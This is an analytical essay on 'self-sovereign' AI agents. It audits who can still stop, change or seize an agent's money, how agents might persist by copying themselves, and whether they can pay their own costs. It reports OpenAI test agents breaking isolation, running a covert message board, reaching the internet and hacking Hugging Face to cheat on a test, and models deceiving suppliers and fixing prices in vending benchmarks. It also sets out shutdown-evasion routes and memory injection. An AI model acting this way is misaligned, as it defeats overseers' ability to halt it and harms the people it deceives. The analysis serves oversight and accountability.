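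The opposite case is an agent that sells an honest service and that nobody can switch off. Ball expects agents like this to exist, alongside others that are both sovereign and rogue. "Rogue" describes how an agent behaves and "sovereign" describes whether other people can stop it, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Neither a break-in nor years of good behaviour shows whether anyone could shut an agent down.

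Calling an agent rogue also requires a standard for its behavior. In the OpenAI case the standard was human approval, but an agent that someone released on purpose may have no principal left to give it. Ball seems to judge such agents by lawfulness and benefit to society, since he would let law-abiding ones trade and shut criminal ones out of the legitimate economy. Anyone who reports that a sovereign agent has "gone rogue" should say whose permission it exceeded or which law it broke.

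He also thinks today's most advanced systems may already have the four capabilities in the definition. *Self-Sovereign Agent* is more cautious, and lists reliability over long tasks and dependable self-modification among the unsolved problems.

### Who the word lets off

Timaite and Castelle object to an earlier step, the use of the word "agent". Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people ascribe in particular situations, not a quantity inside a system. They also argue that it goes together with accountability, so treating something as an agent partly means holding it answerable. They compared six definitions of agents from mid-1990s AI research and found accountability only in Cristiano Castelfranchi's, in which others could expect an agent to return a favour.

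Timaite and Castelle argue that current talk of "increasingly agentic" models has the same gap, and that this is convenient for companies because the public will put less blame on the people who built and sold a model if it believes the model acted. They warn of "agency washing", in which a corporation avoids liability for what its "AI agent" did, and they think legal personhood for such products could give corporations a way to do this.

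"Self-sovereign" could serve this purpose even better than "agent", because it implies that no one else is in charge. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes responsibility as spread across model providers, enclave manufacturers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can stop the agent. That list leaves out whoever deployed the agent. A developer who gives up the ability to shut it down remains responsible for that decision.

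The argument identifies an incentive but doesn't establish how often the label actually shifts blame. Timaite and Castelle cite experimental research suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for another human to hold accountable, which is somewhat reassuring when such a person can be found. Their view also leaves negative sovereignty unchanged. Whether a program counts as an agent may depend on how people regard it, but refusing to call it one would not make it easier to shut down. An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by stating who deployed the program, as in "This developer deployed a program that nobody, including the developer, can now stop."

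### One invented agent, five tests

Suppose a developer launches an agent that translates film subtitles for payment in a stablecoin. Its private key was generated inside an enclave, and its published code has no back door. It runs on one rented machine and buys its inference from one company. The developer hard-coded the goal "keep earning and stay online". The agent sets its own prices, finds its own customers and covers its costs, but it can't copy itself or edit its own code.

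| Claim | Test | Result for the subtitle agent | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral right against interference | Would switching it off wrong the agent itself? | Nothing in the description suggests so | A convincing argument that it has interests of its own |
| Self-government | Can it reconsider its top-level goal and drop it? | No, because the developer hard-coded the goal | An ability to revise the goal and act on the revision |
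| Intelligence autonomy and execution autonomy | Can it handle cases that no rule covers? Can it keep running when one party tries to stop it? | Intelligence autonomy: yes, within its trade. Execution autonomy: no, because the host can switch it off | A fixed script would remove the intelligence autonomy. Surviving the loss of any one supplier would provide the execution autonomy |
| Negative sovereignty | Can anyone acting alone stop it, change it or take its funds? | Yes. The host can stop it and the stablecoin's issuer can freeze its balance, although nobody else can sign with its key | Several independent hosts and inference suppliers, and a currency that no issuer can freeze |
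| The four-property definition | Which of the four properties does it have? | Level 2: operational independence and resource autonomy, no persistence, limited adaptive capability | Setting up new machines and moving its key and memory there unaided would bring it to Level 3 |

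## Checking who can still take the money, halt the program or change it

The subtitle agent failed the test for negative sovereignty because its host could switch it off and the issuer of its stablecoin could freeze its balance. Finding all such parties for a real agent takes an audit of everything it depends on. The audit needs to record how long each party would take to act, since a freeze that takes a week of paperwork won't catch money that can move in a minute. It also needs to record whose order, if any, each party would act on. A hosting company may act on its own terms of service or wait for a court, while a developer with a copy of the key can act without anyone's permission.

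### Who can sign

The audit of the money starts with where the private key came from. If the developer generated it on a laptop and then loaded it into the agent, the developer may still have a copy, and a promise to have deleted that copy doesn't prove it is gone. Moving the old key into an enclave doesn't help, because the enclave protects only the copy inside it. The code in the enclave has to generate a new key, and the money has to move to the new address. An evaluator should check that the attested code generates the key and that the funds are at the resulting address. The evaluator should also check for backups, because a developer who worries about losing everything in a hardware failure will want a recovery copy, and whoever keeps it can empty the address within minutes.

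Several parties can also share control of a key. In threshold signing, which Allen and colleagues describe as the basis of commercial custody services, n parties each hold a piece of the key and at least t of them must take part to produce a signature. Nobody ever assembles the whole key. Taking the money and blocking it then require different numbers of parties:

parties needed to take the funds = t

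parties needed to block every payment = n − t + 1

Suppose the agent, its developer and a custody company hold one piece each, and any two can sign. The developer and the company can take the money together, or block the agent by both refusing to sign, but neither can do these things alone. If there are only two pieces, held by the agent and the company, and every payment needs both, the company can block every payment by itself but can't take any money by itself. These formulas count parties, so the evaluator has to find out who controls each piece, and treat two pieces on servers run by the same company as belonging to one party.

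A wallet can also be a smart contract with its own rules. Algithami explains that newer Ethereum standards separate permission to make a payment from possession of a key. The rules might let the agent spend $50 a day and let the developer replace the agent's key. Proof that nobody copied the agent's key would then not rule out the developer taking the money, because the developer could appoint a new key and spend with it. The spending caps on Coinbase's Agentic Wallets raise a similar problem, since whoever sets the cap can lower it. For any such wallet, the evaluator needs to know who can change its rules and whether a change takes effect at once or after a delay.

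### What the money is

An agent may not control its balance even if it alone controls the key. A stablecoin balance is an entry in the issuer's smart contract. The contracts behind the two largest dollar stablecoins, Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT, let the issuer block an address. The contract then refuses transfers from that address, even if the agent signs them with a valid key.

The issuer can freeze the tokens without the host, the validators or the holder of the key. The freeze takes one transaction. Most of the delay comes earlier, while the issuer decides whether to act on a request from the police, a court or a sanctions authority, and the agent can keep spending in the meantime. A freeze leaves the tokens where they are, so a victim who wants compensation needs the issuer to do something more, such as cancelling the frozen tokens and issuing replacements. The evaluator should check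 the contract and the issuer's terms for that power separately.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* proposes freezing or seizing an agent's funds after it causes harm. This works if the agent keeps its savings in USDC, but it doesn't work in the same way for bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer. One validator can leave the agent's payments out of the blocks it assembles, but another can include them. As Allen and colleagues explain, public blockchains are designed to stay usable even when an adversary controls some of the validators. A token that represents bitcoin on another blockchain can differ from bitcoin in this respect, despite its name, because a company or group usually holds the actual bitcoin and may be able to refuse to redeem the token.

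An agent that holds a coin with no issuer, such as ether, risks running out of money sooner if the price falls, because its bills stay the same. With $1,000 in ether and costs of $25 a day, it can run for 40 days without income. If ether drops by 30%, the remaining $700 lasts 28 days.

Somebody also has to turn the coins into ordinary money eventually, usually through an exchange. Exchanges check their customers' identities, and they can lock an account or refuse coins that they trace to a particular address. An agent that pays every supplier in cryptocurrency has no exchange account to lose, but its suppliers probably do, because a data centre pays for its electricity in dollars or euros. A supplier may therefore turn away coins that it expects to have trouble selling. This pressure works only if several exchanges act alike, so a single exchange belongs on the list only if the agent, or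 a supplier it can't replace, depends on it.

### The model

An agent that runs on a closed model, where the supplier keeps the weights and sells access, stops working when the supplier closes the account. The supplier can do that in minutes under its own usage policy. It can also change the agent without halting it, by swapping in a different model under the same product name or adding a filter, and the developer may find out only when the agent starts behaving differently. If the agent buys access through a reseller, cutting it off takes longer because the supplier has to ask the reseller which customer is involved.

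Nobody has the same power over published weights. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) place models on a scale from services for selected partners, through paid access, to published weights and other people's altered copies of them. They argue that publication is irreversible, and that altered copies appear within days and cannot be recalled by the original developer. They also cite a study by Casper and colleagues of sixteen open technical problems with such models. It found that none of the standard safety tools for closed models, such as input and output filters or central monitoring, can be relied on once anyone can modify the weights.

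So the maker of a published model is off the list, though a supplier may remain. Running a capable model takes powerful hardware, and an agent is likely to rent it from an inference company, which can refuse service as easily as a closed supplier can. But other companies can run the same model, so an agent that can switch to one of them unaided loses very little. If its code can use only one company and nobody is around to edit the code, published weights protect it no more than closed ones.

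### The machine

Whoever operates the machine can turn it off in seconds, even without being able to see what it is doing. Hu and Rong stress that the owner of an enclave machine cannot know what computation it hosts, and they conclude that such owners are technically unable to comply with orders about content. But an owner can still comply with an order to turn off a particular server. Someone would first have to learn that the agent is running on that server, which the enclave makes harder.

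In a decentralised computing market, the host may change from week to week, but a single copy of the agent still has only one host at a time. That host can halt the agent alone unless it can restart elsewhere without help. Running the agent on home hardware removes the hosting company. Hu and Rong, in the later paper, give the example of a Mac Mini running a compressed model with 27 billion parameters, which no authority would find by searching cloud companies' records. But the Mac Mini's owner can still halt the agent by unplugging the machine.

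### New versions and sealed code

Someone can change an agent without access to its model by editing its harness, the engineers' term for the instructions, tool permissions, memory and limits around the model. Hu and Rong consider the harness the main influence on what a deployed agent does. For example, anyone who can edit the standing instructions can make a translation agent send spam. The evaluator should check where the agent loads those instructions from and whether it fetches updates when it restarts. If it fetches them from a code repository, the repository's owner can change the agent, and the company that hosts the repository may be able to block or remove the code.

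Smart contracts need the same check. Developers often let whoever holds an administrator's key replace the code, because otherwise nobody could fix a bug. Some projects give that power to a vote of token holders, but Allen and colleagues report that such projects often keep their treasuries in wallets controlled by a group of trusted signers, and that many have a "security council" that can overturn votes. In those cases, the list should include the signers' names and how many of them have to agree.

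An enclave's attestation shows which program is running when the hardware signs the statement, but not which program may replace it later. If the enclave releases its stored key to any later version that carries the developer's signature, the developer can install a version that hands over the key. If it releases the key only to the identical program, the developer can't take the key, but nobody can repair a fault either, unless the program already contains a way to pass its money to a successor. Some designs keep the list of approved versions in a smart contract, so whoever can edit that contract controls the enclave's contents.

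The chip's manufacturer has a narrower power. It issues the certificates that let others verify attestations, and it can revoke them, for instance after discovering a flaw in a chip. A running enclave keeps running after a revocation, but its hardware is no longer trusted, so a service that releases keys only to attested machines may refuse the agent after its next restart.

Hu and Rong say the manufacturer cannot access an enclave remotely, since it designed the enclave to prevent that. But Allen and colleagues point out that nobody can rule out a back door in the hardware, and that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. The fake enclave wouldn't necessarily give anyone access to one that is already running, but it could join a network of enclaves undetected, which is dangerous for an agent whose network shares secrets among its members.

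Researchers have broken enclave protections more than once, so an evaluator should check who has physical access to the machine before writing "nobody" next to a sealed key. Cloud companies guard their buildings, and for this reason Allen and colleagues describe commercial enclave services as a joint product of the chip maker and the cloud operator. On a market where independent owners offer their machines, a stranger may have physical access. Recent designs tie the attestation to evidence that the machine is registered hardware in a secured data centre. That makes the key safer, but it puts an identifiable operator back on the list of parties who can halt the agent.

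A host may also be able to alter a sealed agent's memory. It can interrupt the enclave and restart it from an earlier saved state, which erases everything the agent has recorded since then. The agent's payments remain on the blockchain, but it may no longer have a record of why it made them. To guard against this, enclaves on several machines can confirm the latest state to one another, or a blockchain can keep track of it. Allen and colleagues cite work showing that developers often connect the blockchain version incorrectly, and that a correct connection can slow the system considerably.

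### Outside accounts, and anyone who can send it text

Many agents need an email address, a social media profile or a seller's account on a marketplace, and the company that provides it can suspend it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* attributes many of the risks that deployed agents face to platforms, which can suspend accounts, limit requests and change their policies. Losing an account seldom halts the program directly. If the subtitle agent finds all its customers on one marketplace, has $600 saved and spends $20 a day, a suspension leaves it 30 days to find customers elsewhere before its money runs out. The audit should record that the marketplace controls the agent's income and could stop the agent in 30 days if it finds no other customers.

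People with no formal power over an agent can sometimes change it. Allen and colleagues describe memory injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that the agent reads and stores, then later retrieves and treats as reliable. They cite experiments by Patlan and colleagues on agents built with ElizaOS, a framework for agents that manage cryptocurrency. Small corruptions of the stored context could induce these agents to make unauthorised transactions. An enclave can keep the host from editing the agent's memory, but it can't verify that a new message is true. Memory injection may fail, so authorities shouldn't plan to stop an agent this way, but it does undercut the claim that a sealed key makes an agent's money safe from everyone else.

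### The subtitle agent, audited

Suppose the subtitle agent buys inference from a closed service and keeps its $600 in USDC. Its enclave releases the key only to an exact copy of the program. The table shows what the audit would find. The times are rough and assume each party has already identified the agent's account, address or machine.

| Override | Who can do it alone | How fast | On whose order |
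|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the money with the key | Nobody, if the enclave holds | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Freeze the money | The stablecoin's issuer | Minutes, after a decision that may take days or longer | The issuer's policy, a court or a sanctions authority |
| Stop its thinking | The model's supplier | Minutes | The supplier's policy or a court |
| Stop the program | The host | Seconds | The host's terms or a court |
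| Change its behaviour | The model's supplier, by changing the model | From the next request | The supplier's own decision |
| Cut off its income | The marketplace | About 30 days until the money runs out | The marketplace's terms |

The sealed key stops the developer and the host from spending the $600, but it doesn't keep the agent running. If the model's supplier closes the account, the enclave still holds a working key, but the agent can't decide what to sign. If the host then wipes the machine, the key may be lost for good, along with any chance that the agent could send the money to someone it harmed. Before having the machine wiped, an authority that wants to compensate victims should find out whether the issuer can replace frozen tokens.

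Swapping the stablecoin for ether would remove only the issuer from the table. Running a published model on the same rented machine would remove the supplier of the closed model. After either change, the developer could truthfully advertise the agent as more independent, but the host could still stop it in seconds.

### Whether hard layers add up

Hu and Rong give the fullest account of where resistance to override comes from. They describe a stack of six layers, from cables and data centres up to the agent itself. Telecommunications companies own the bottom layer and are subject to national law, but traffic can take other paths when a link breaks. At the top, the agent's weights, memory and keys are inside the enclave. Hu and Rong argue that the protective properties of all the layers combine into an overall hardness.

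This stack leaves out several parties from the audit. It puts the weights inside the enclave, so it doesn't include a supplier that keeps the weights and sells access. It also omits stablecoin issuers and outside accounts, even though Hu and Rong call a social media company a single point of failure for Truth Terminal, one of their own examples.

The idea that hardness accumulates also runs into some simple arithmetic. Let h₁ be the smallest number of parties who could disable the first layer by acting together, h₂ the same for the second, and so on. If the agent needs all k layers, then

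parties needed to halt the agent = min(h₁, h₂, …, h_k)

Suppose an agent uses a blockchain that 300 validators would have to act together to halt, can move unaided among four hosts, and depends on one closed model. The minimum number of parties needed to stop it is one, because the model's provider can cut it off alone. Doubling the number of validators doesn't change that. Replacing the closed model with a published one that three companies offer raises the minimum to three, provided the agent can switch among the companies.

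Extra layers can even make an agent more likely to fail. Suppose each layer the agent needs has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. An agent that needs only one layer has a 95% chance of lasting the year, while one that needs six has a chance of 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Hu and Rong come close to this reading when they write that an agent remains "vulnerable to failures at any layer".

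Their claim holds for barriers along a single route. Someone who wants to copy a sealed key may have to get past the guards at a data centre and then defeat the enclave. If the two steps have independent 10% and 20% chances of success, the chance of doing both is 2%. Each added barrier makes that route harder but has no effect on the separate route through the model's supplier. Layers can also weaken each other, as when a market of anonymous hardware owners gives strangers physical access to the enclaves.

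In their later paper, Hu and Rong use a different set of layers: model weights, training, compute, harness, identity and ownership. They argue that partial decentralisation across these layers "compounds", so control can fail even if no single layer is fully decentralised. They distinguish two such failures: an accountability gap, in which nobody can identify a responsible principal, and an incapacitation gap, in which everyone may know the principal, but the principal can't change or stop the running system.

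The accountability gap could plausibly compound, because an investigator may have to trace an anonymous wallet, then a reseller, then a harness that someone copied and altered, and each step adds work. But a single essential supplier can halt the agent without knowing who the principal is. For example, its host can turn off the server.

Hu and Rong give a better argument against relying on the weakest layer, which is that it may not stay in place. They note that an agent on an ordinary cloud can move to home hardware or a decentralised market once pressure begins, and that these options are getting cheaper. An audit describes the agent's setup only on the date it is done, and a soft layer gives lasting control only if neither the agent nor a human helper can replace it before someone uses it. If the agent needs a human helper to move, that person also belongs on the list, because they can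 refuse and a court may be able to forbid them to help.

### When copies outrun removals

An agent that copies itself to several hosts can survive losing any one of them if it meets the condition in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that new copies appear faster than existing ones are removed. This condition assumes that each removal takes away one copy, but a model supplier shared by all the copies can stop them all at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that the supplier recognises the copies as one customer and cuts them off. The chance that any survive the year is then at most 0.9¹², or about 28%, whether there are ten copies or ten thousand. Adding copies that use the same supplier may even lower that chance, because ten thousand similar customers are easier to notice than ten. A stablecoin issuer that freezes a shared wallet has much the same effect, except that the copies keep running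 until their bills come due.

Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, expects future swarms to combine models from different companies and spread over dozens of cloud providers, which would make them extremely difficult to dismantle. If he is right, a single supplier's refusal would remove only some of the agents. But the removals might not be independent. According to Allen and colleagues, different AI models tend to fail in similar ways, and prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. Providers can also warn one another. An estimate of persistence that treats each copy's removal as independent will therefore be too high, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

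The removal rate also depends on how quickly someone notices that there is something to remove. In a recent case, even a company with complete control of the hardware was slow to notice.

### The agents that never left OpenAI's machines

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, happened in July 2026. The agents' weights never left OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could have halted the agents at any time without asking a supplier, an issuer or a court.

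OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work in isolation, with access to an internal service that supplied software packages. They turned the service into a message board, where the first entry dates from 12 May, and later used the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage of the service in early July didn't understand what those signs meant. They revoked credentials and had rebuilt the service by 8 July, which wiped the message board. Agents had a new board and internet access again the same day.

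The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company began stopping the test runs that day. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) says it then deactivated and encrypted the internal research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

Eight days passed between the first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the alert, and about seven weeks between the first internal sightings and the halt. The power to stop the agents was of little use during that time because nobody who understood the danger was using it. When an audit records how long each override takes, it has to include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, which was nearly all of the time OpenAI took. The rebuild also shows that closing one route has limited effect while the agents keep running.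 Stopping the runs was more effective because the agents had no other machines to run on.

Hugging Face had a different kind of control, since it could shut the agents out of its systems but couldn't switch them off. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's later presentation, that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

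Who controls a system can also change during an incident. On 19 July, the day of the alert, agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster that supported the virtual machines used in testing. An audit from the start of the month would have listed only OpenAI's staff as administrators. OpenAI still physically controlled the hardware, so it could still cut the power.

The case is little evidence of how hard it would be to halt agents that tried to stay running, because these agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident.

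Better monitoring might have shortened the delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's technical report (2026) concludes that the guardrails it uses for public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, though this is the company's judgement of its own tools, made after the event. It had left such safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The halt began on 19 July, so the only evidence of how quickly it worked comes from OpenAI.

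## Checking whether the agent earns what it costs

OpenAI's agents never had to earn anything to keep running, because OpenAI paid for their hardware. An agent that rents its own machine has to earn the rent, and it stops when the money runs out, even if nobody has decided to stop it. So an evaluator has to check an agent's accounts as well as find out who can override it.

### The break-even condition

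*Self-Sovereign Agent* counts an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, is at least its operating cost over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue, and E[R] is its average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. C_inf is the cost of inference, whether the agent pays per token or rents a graphics processor. C_tool covers outside services, such as paid data or an image generator. C_cloud is the rent for a server and storage, and C_tx covers the fees for moving cryptocurrency. C_retry is the money lost on failed attempts, which is easy to underestimate. If an agent succeeds at a job one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, it pays for an average of ten attempts per job it can charge for.

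The formula suits an agent that sells digital services. An agent that runs a shop also has to buy stock, and one that hires people has to pay them, so an evaluator should subtract those costs from revenue first. The evaluator should also count the developer's unpaid work as a cost, because an agent that clears $30 a week but needs two hours of repairs from its developer is being subsidized.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee survival, because it concerns only the average. Suppose the weekly surplus averages μ with a standard deviation of σ, the weeks are independent, and the agent has savings of S. The chance that it ever runs out of money is then roughly

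exp(−2μS / σ²)

An agent whose surplus averages $32, with a standard deviation of $100, has about a 28% chance of eventually going broke if it has $200 saved and about a 2% chance if it has $600 saved.

### A gift can look like a living

*Self-Sovereign Agent* contains two figures that allow a rough budget, although they come from different systems. The AI company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $168 for a week of running continuously. The developer Luis Benavides reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week. An agent with that cost and that income would have about $32 left before paying for tools, transaction fees, failed attempts and possibly hosting.

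Nobody has shown that one agent can do both. The publishing agent may have cost far more than a dollar an hour, and its income averaged ten cents a post over a single week. The budget shows that the margin would be thin even if everything went well. An agent that could switch itself off between jobs would need less, since 40 hours a week would cost only $40, but something else would have to wake it up.

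Now suppose that somebody gives the same agent $50,000 and it never earns a cent. It can run for

$50,000 / $168 per week ≈ 298 weeks

or more than five and a half years. If it earns $100 a week, its weekly loss falls to $68 and the gift lasts about 735 weeks, or 14 years. In both cases the agent would hold its own money and pay its own bills the whole time, and an observer could easily take it for a going concern. But it would be spending somebody else's money, and a long life is evidence of earning only if the starting balance was small.

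An evaluator can check whether the agent earns what it costs by comparing its income, excluding gifts, starting money and any rise in the price of its coins, with its full costs for the same weeks. The wallet's public record won't show every cost, such as a server that the developer pays for by credit card, so the evaluator needs the bills as well. The evaluator should also rule out circular sales, in which the developer is the customer.

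### What freelance work would bring in

*Self-Sovereign Agent* lists the lack of tests that measure both revenue and cost as an obstacle to judging self-sufficiency. Existing tests mostly measure whether an agent can do the work. One example is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, audio and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most of the evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

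When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Its accepted projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it had mostly succeeded at the cheaper ones. The newest scores are much higher, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The Center for AI Safety also reports the maximum it let each model spend per project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts the average project at $632.60. Together, these figures allow an estimate of whether the work would cover its costs.

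| Model | Automation rate | Spending cap per project | Cap divided by automation rate | Average income per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | about $800 | about $40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | about $600 | about $53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | about $950 | about $100 |

The fourth column is what each accepted project would cost if the model always spent its full budget. That overstates the cost, since the Center set budgets that most runs would not reach. The last column assumes the accepted projects were of average value, which is probably too generous, since Manus's were worth about half the average. If Fable 5's accepted projects were of average value, it would break even if it spent under $100 per attempt. If they were worth as little as Manus's, it would have to spend under $50. The most capable model isn't clearly the most profitable here, because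 Opus 4.8 succeeds half as often on a third of the budget.

A real agent wouldn't take jobs at random. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that it only needs to be profitable in some narrow trade, and even the agents of 2025 did well at logos, sound effects and written reports. But to pick jobs profitably, an agent has to know when its work is good enough, and the Center for AI Safety found that its worker agents tended to overrate their own work. Its automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. An agent that trusted such a judge would deliver a lot of work that clients would reject.

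The index does measure cost savings, but it leaves out the money spent on failed attempts because, as Scale Labs explains, a failed project counts as a saving of zero. If an agent spends $150 on a failed attempt and the client then pays a person $200, the project has cost the client $350 in total. The index also excludes work that involves talking to the client, and it supplies every agent with ready-made jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) make the related criticism in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply full automation. An agent living on its earnings would have to find clients, agree on prices and get paid.

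### Simulated and real vending machines

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) covers more of the business. Models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees, and the benchmark tests whether they can stay coherent over more than 20 million tokens. In Andon Labs' harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and is scored on its bank balance after a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business.

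Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra first, with an average balance of $15,515, and GPT-6 Sol second, with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5, which averaged $11,182.

The amount left after paying for the model is harder to estimate. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, a run takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, and the agent's instructions set the price of output at $100 per million. If the simulation deducts that charge, the balances already include some running cost, though at an invented price. If it doesn't, the cost can be roughly estimated from real prices. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Astra at $50 per million output tokens and $10 per million input tokens. At those prices, the output would cost $3,000 to $5,000,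 and rereading the context at every step could add up to about $4,000 before discounts. Astra's simulated profit would cover both, but the revenue is the weak point of this estimate because it comes from simulated customers.

Some of the profit also came from conduct that real suppliers might not tolerate. Andon Labs reports that all three models in its September test deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The three didn't collude with one another, but Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 organised price-fixing earlier in the year and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated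 supplier bids while reaching what was then a record balance. A real supplier could sue or refuse further orders, so these balances probably overstate what the same models could earn honestly, though by an unknown amount.

Agents running real shops have done worse. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in mid-2025, Claude ran a small office shop in San Francisco. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first because of a discount scheme and other mistakes. In December, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* put an agent in charge of a kiosk in the newspaper's offices and gave it $1,000 and a second agent as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke. Newer models would presumably do better than the older ones used in these trials.

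Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports over $14,000 in sales from seven real machines and notes that these are not profits. None of these figures includes the cost of running the model. The wages of the person who fills a real machine also belong in the budget.

### Income that depends on being noticed

Agents can also get money from trading, token sales and gifts. Many agents that hold their own funds became known as curiosities, so an evaluator should ask how much income would remain after the public lost interest.

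Payment for work should be the most durable income, provided the customers want the result and don't care who made it. A customer who buys film subtitles will buy more next month if they are good. Some work still depends on attention. A blog earns from its readers, and an agent that sells posts about being an AI may lose them. One useful check is whether customers would pay an unknown script the same price.

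An agent that trades needs capital, though not an audience. If it costs $168 a week, it must earn $8,736 a year after fees to break even, which is a return of about 17% on $50,000 or 87% on $10,000. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites several studies of language models as traders, but a trading record is persuasive only if it is long enough to include a bad market, because rising prices can make any holder of cryptocurrency look skilled.

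According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, most existing agents of this kind rely on a single source of income, typically a meme coin, a token whose price depends almost entirely on its popularity. Truth Terminal is the best-known example. Suppose an agent receives 1% of the value of trades in its token. It needs $16,800 of trading a week to cover its weekly costs of $168. If trading falls by 95%, it receives $8.40. If it holds its savings in the same token, they may shrink at the same time.

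Gifts to an agent usually stop when people lose interest in it, but the agent keeps the money it has already received. An agent that never earned enough to support itself but received one large gift while it was famous could therefore outlast one that earns a little every week.

### Why competition may leave little over

Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that running costs are the only intrinsic limit on how far such agents can multiply. Most software costs almost nothing to run, but a language model needs a lot of computation. At a dollar an hour each, ten thousand copies would cost $1.68 million a week. Ball thinks nearly every other limit would have to come from people and their institutions.

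He also expects competition among agents to push the price of gig work down until it barely covers their costs. Say a job costs an agent $5, including failed attempts, and customers pay $20. The $15 margin attracts other developers and lets the agent pay for copies of itself. Each newcomer can win customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls until it barely covers the $5. Human freelancers face similar competition, but it grows more slowly because a new translator takes years to train, while an agent can start another copy of itself in minutes.

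One version of Vending-Bench tests this on a small scale by having several models run machines at the same location. In Andon Labs' September games, GPT-6 Sol finished with $10,530, 27% less than it averaged alone. Grok 4.7 finished 25% below its solo average, and Opus 5.5 finished 12% below. All three were still far above subsistence, but each had only two competitors.

Evidence from the freelance market is similar for simple work. Upwork (2026) reports that new contracts for generative AI and creative production grew 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell 13%. Freelancers doing more complex work with AI earned 45% more. The figures describe people using AI, so they are only indirect evidence about agents working alone, but they suggest that competition lowers pay for routine jobs first.

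Ball's argument depends on customers seeing the agents as interchangeable. An agent with a good reputation might keep its prices up, and Xu proposes public scores for past performance that could have this effect, since a new copy would start without one. But reputation may do little to protect prices. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. In the jobs most exposed to AI, profiles, education, work history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

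Cheaper computing would allow more agents to exist, but it wouldn't necessarily make them richer, because competition would pass the savings on to customers. A market that pays agents $1 million a week can support about 5,950 of them if each costs $168 a week to run, and ten times as many if that cost falls by 90%. Running costs therefore limit the number of agents, but that limit rises as inference gets cheaper. It doesn't apply to an agent that is funded by a gift or steals its computing.

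Prices can also go up. Artificial Analysis found that Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as the model before it, though on coding tasks it used about a third of the tokens and cost roughly the same per task. An agent with no margin couldn't cover an increase in its cost per task. Even an agent with a small surplus couldn't afford to copy itself quickly. With a surplus of $32 a week, it would need more than five weeks to save for a copy's first week of running costs, and with $2 a week it would need 84 weeks.

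### Losing the power to stop paying

While a sponsor pays an agent's bills, the agent stops running if the payments stop. This happens if the sponsor cancels the card or it expires, so the sponsor doesn't need to find the server, obtain a court order or even notice that something is wrong. Once the agent earns enough to cover its costs, it keeps running unless somebody acts to stop it.

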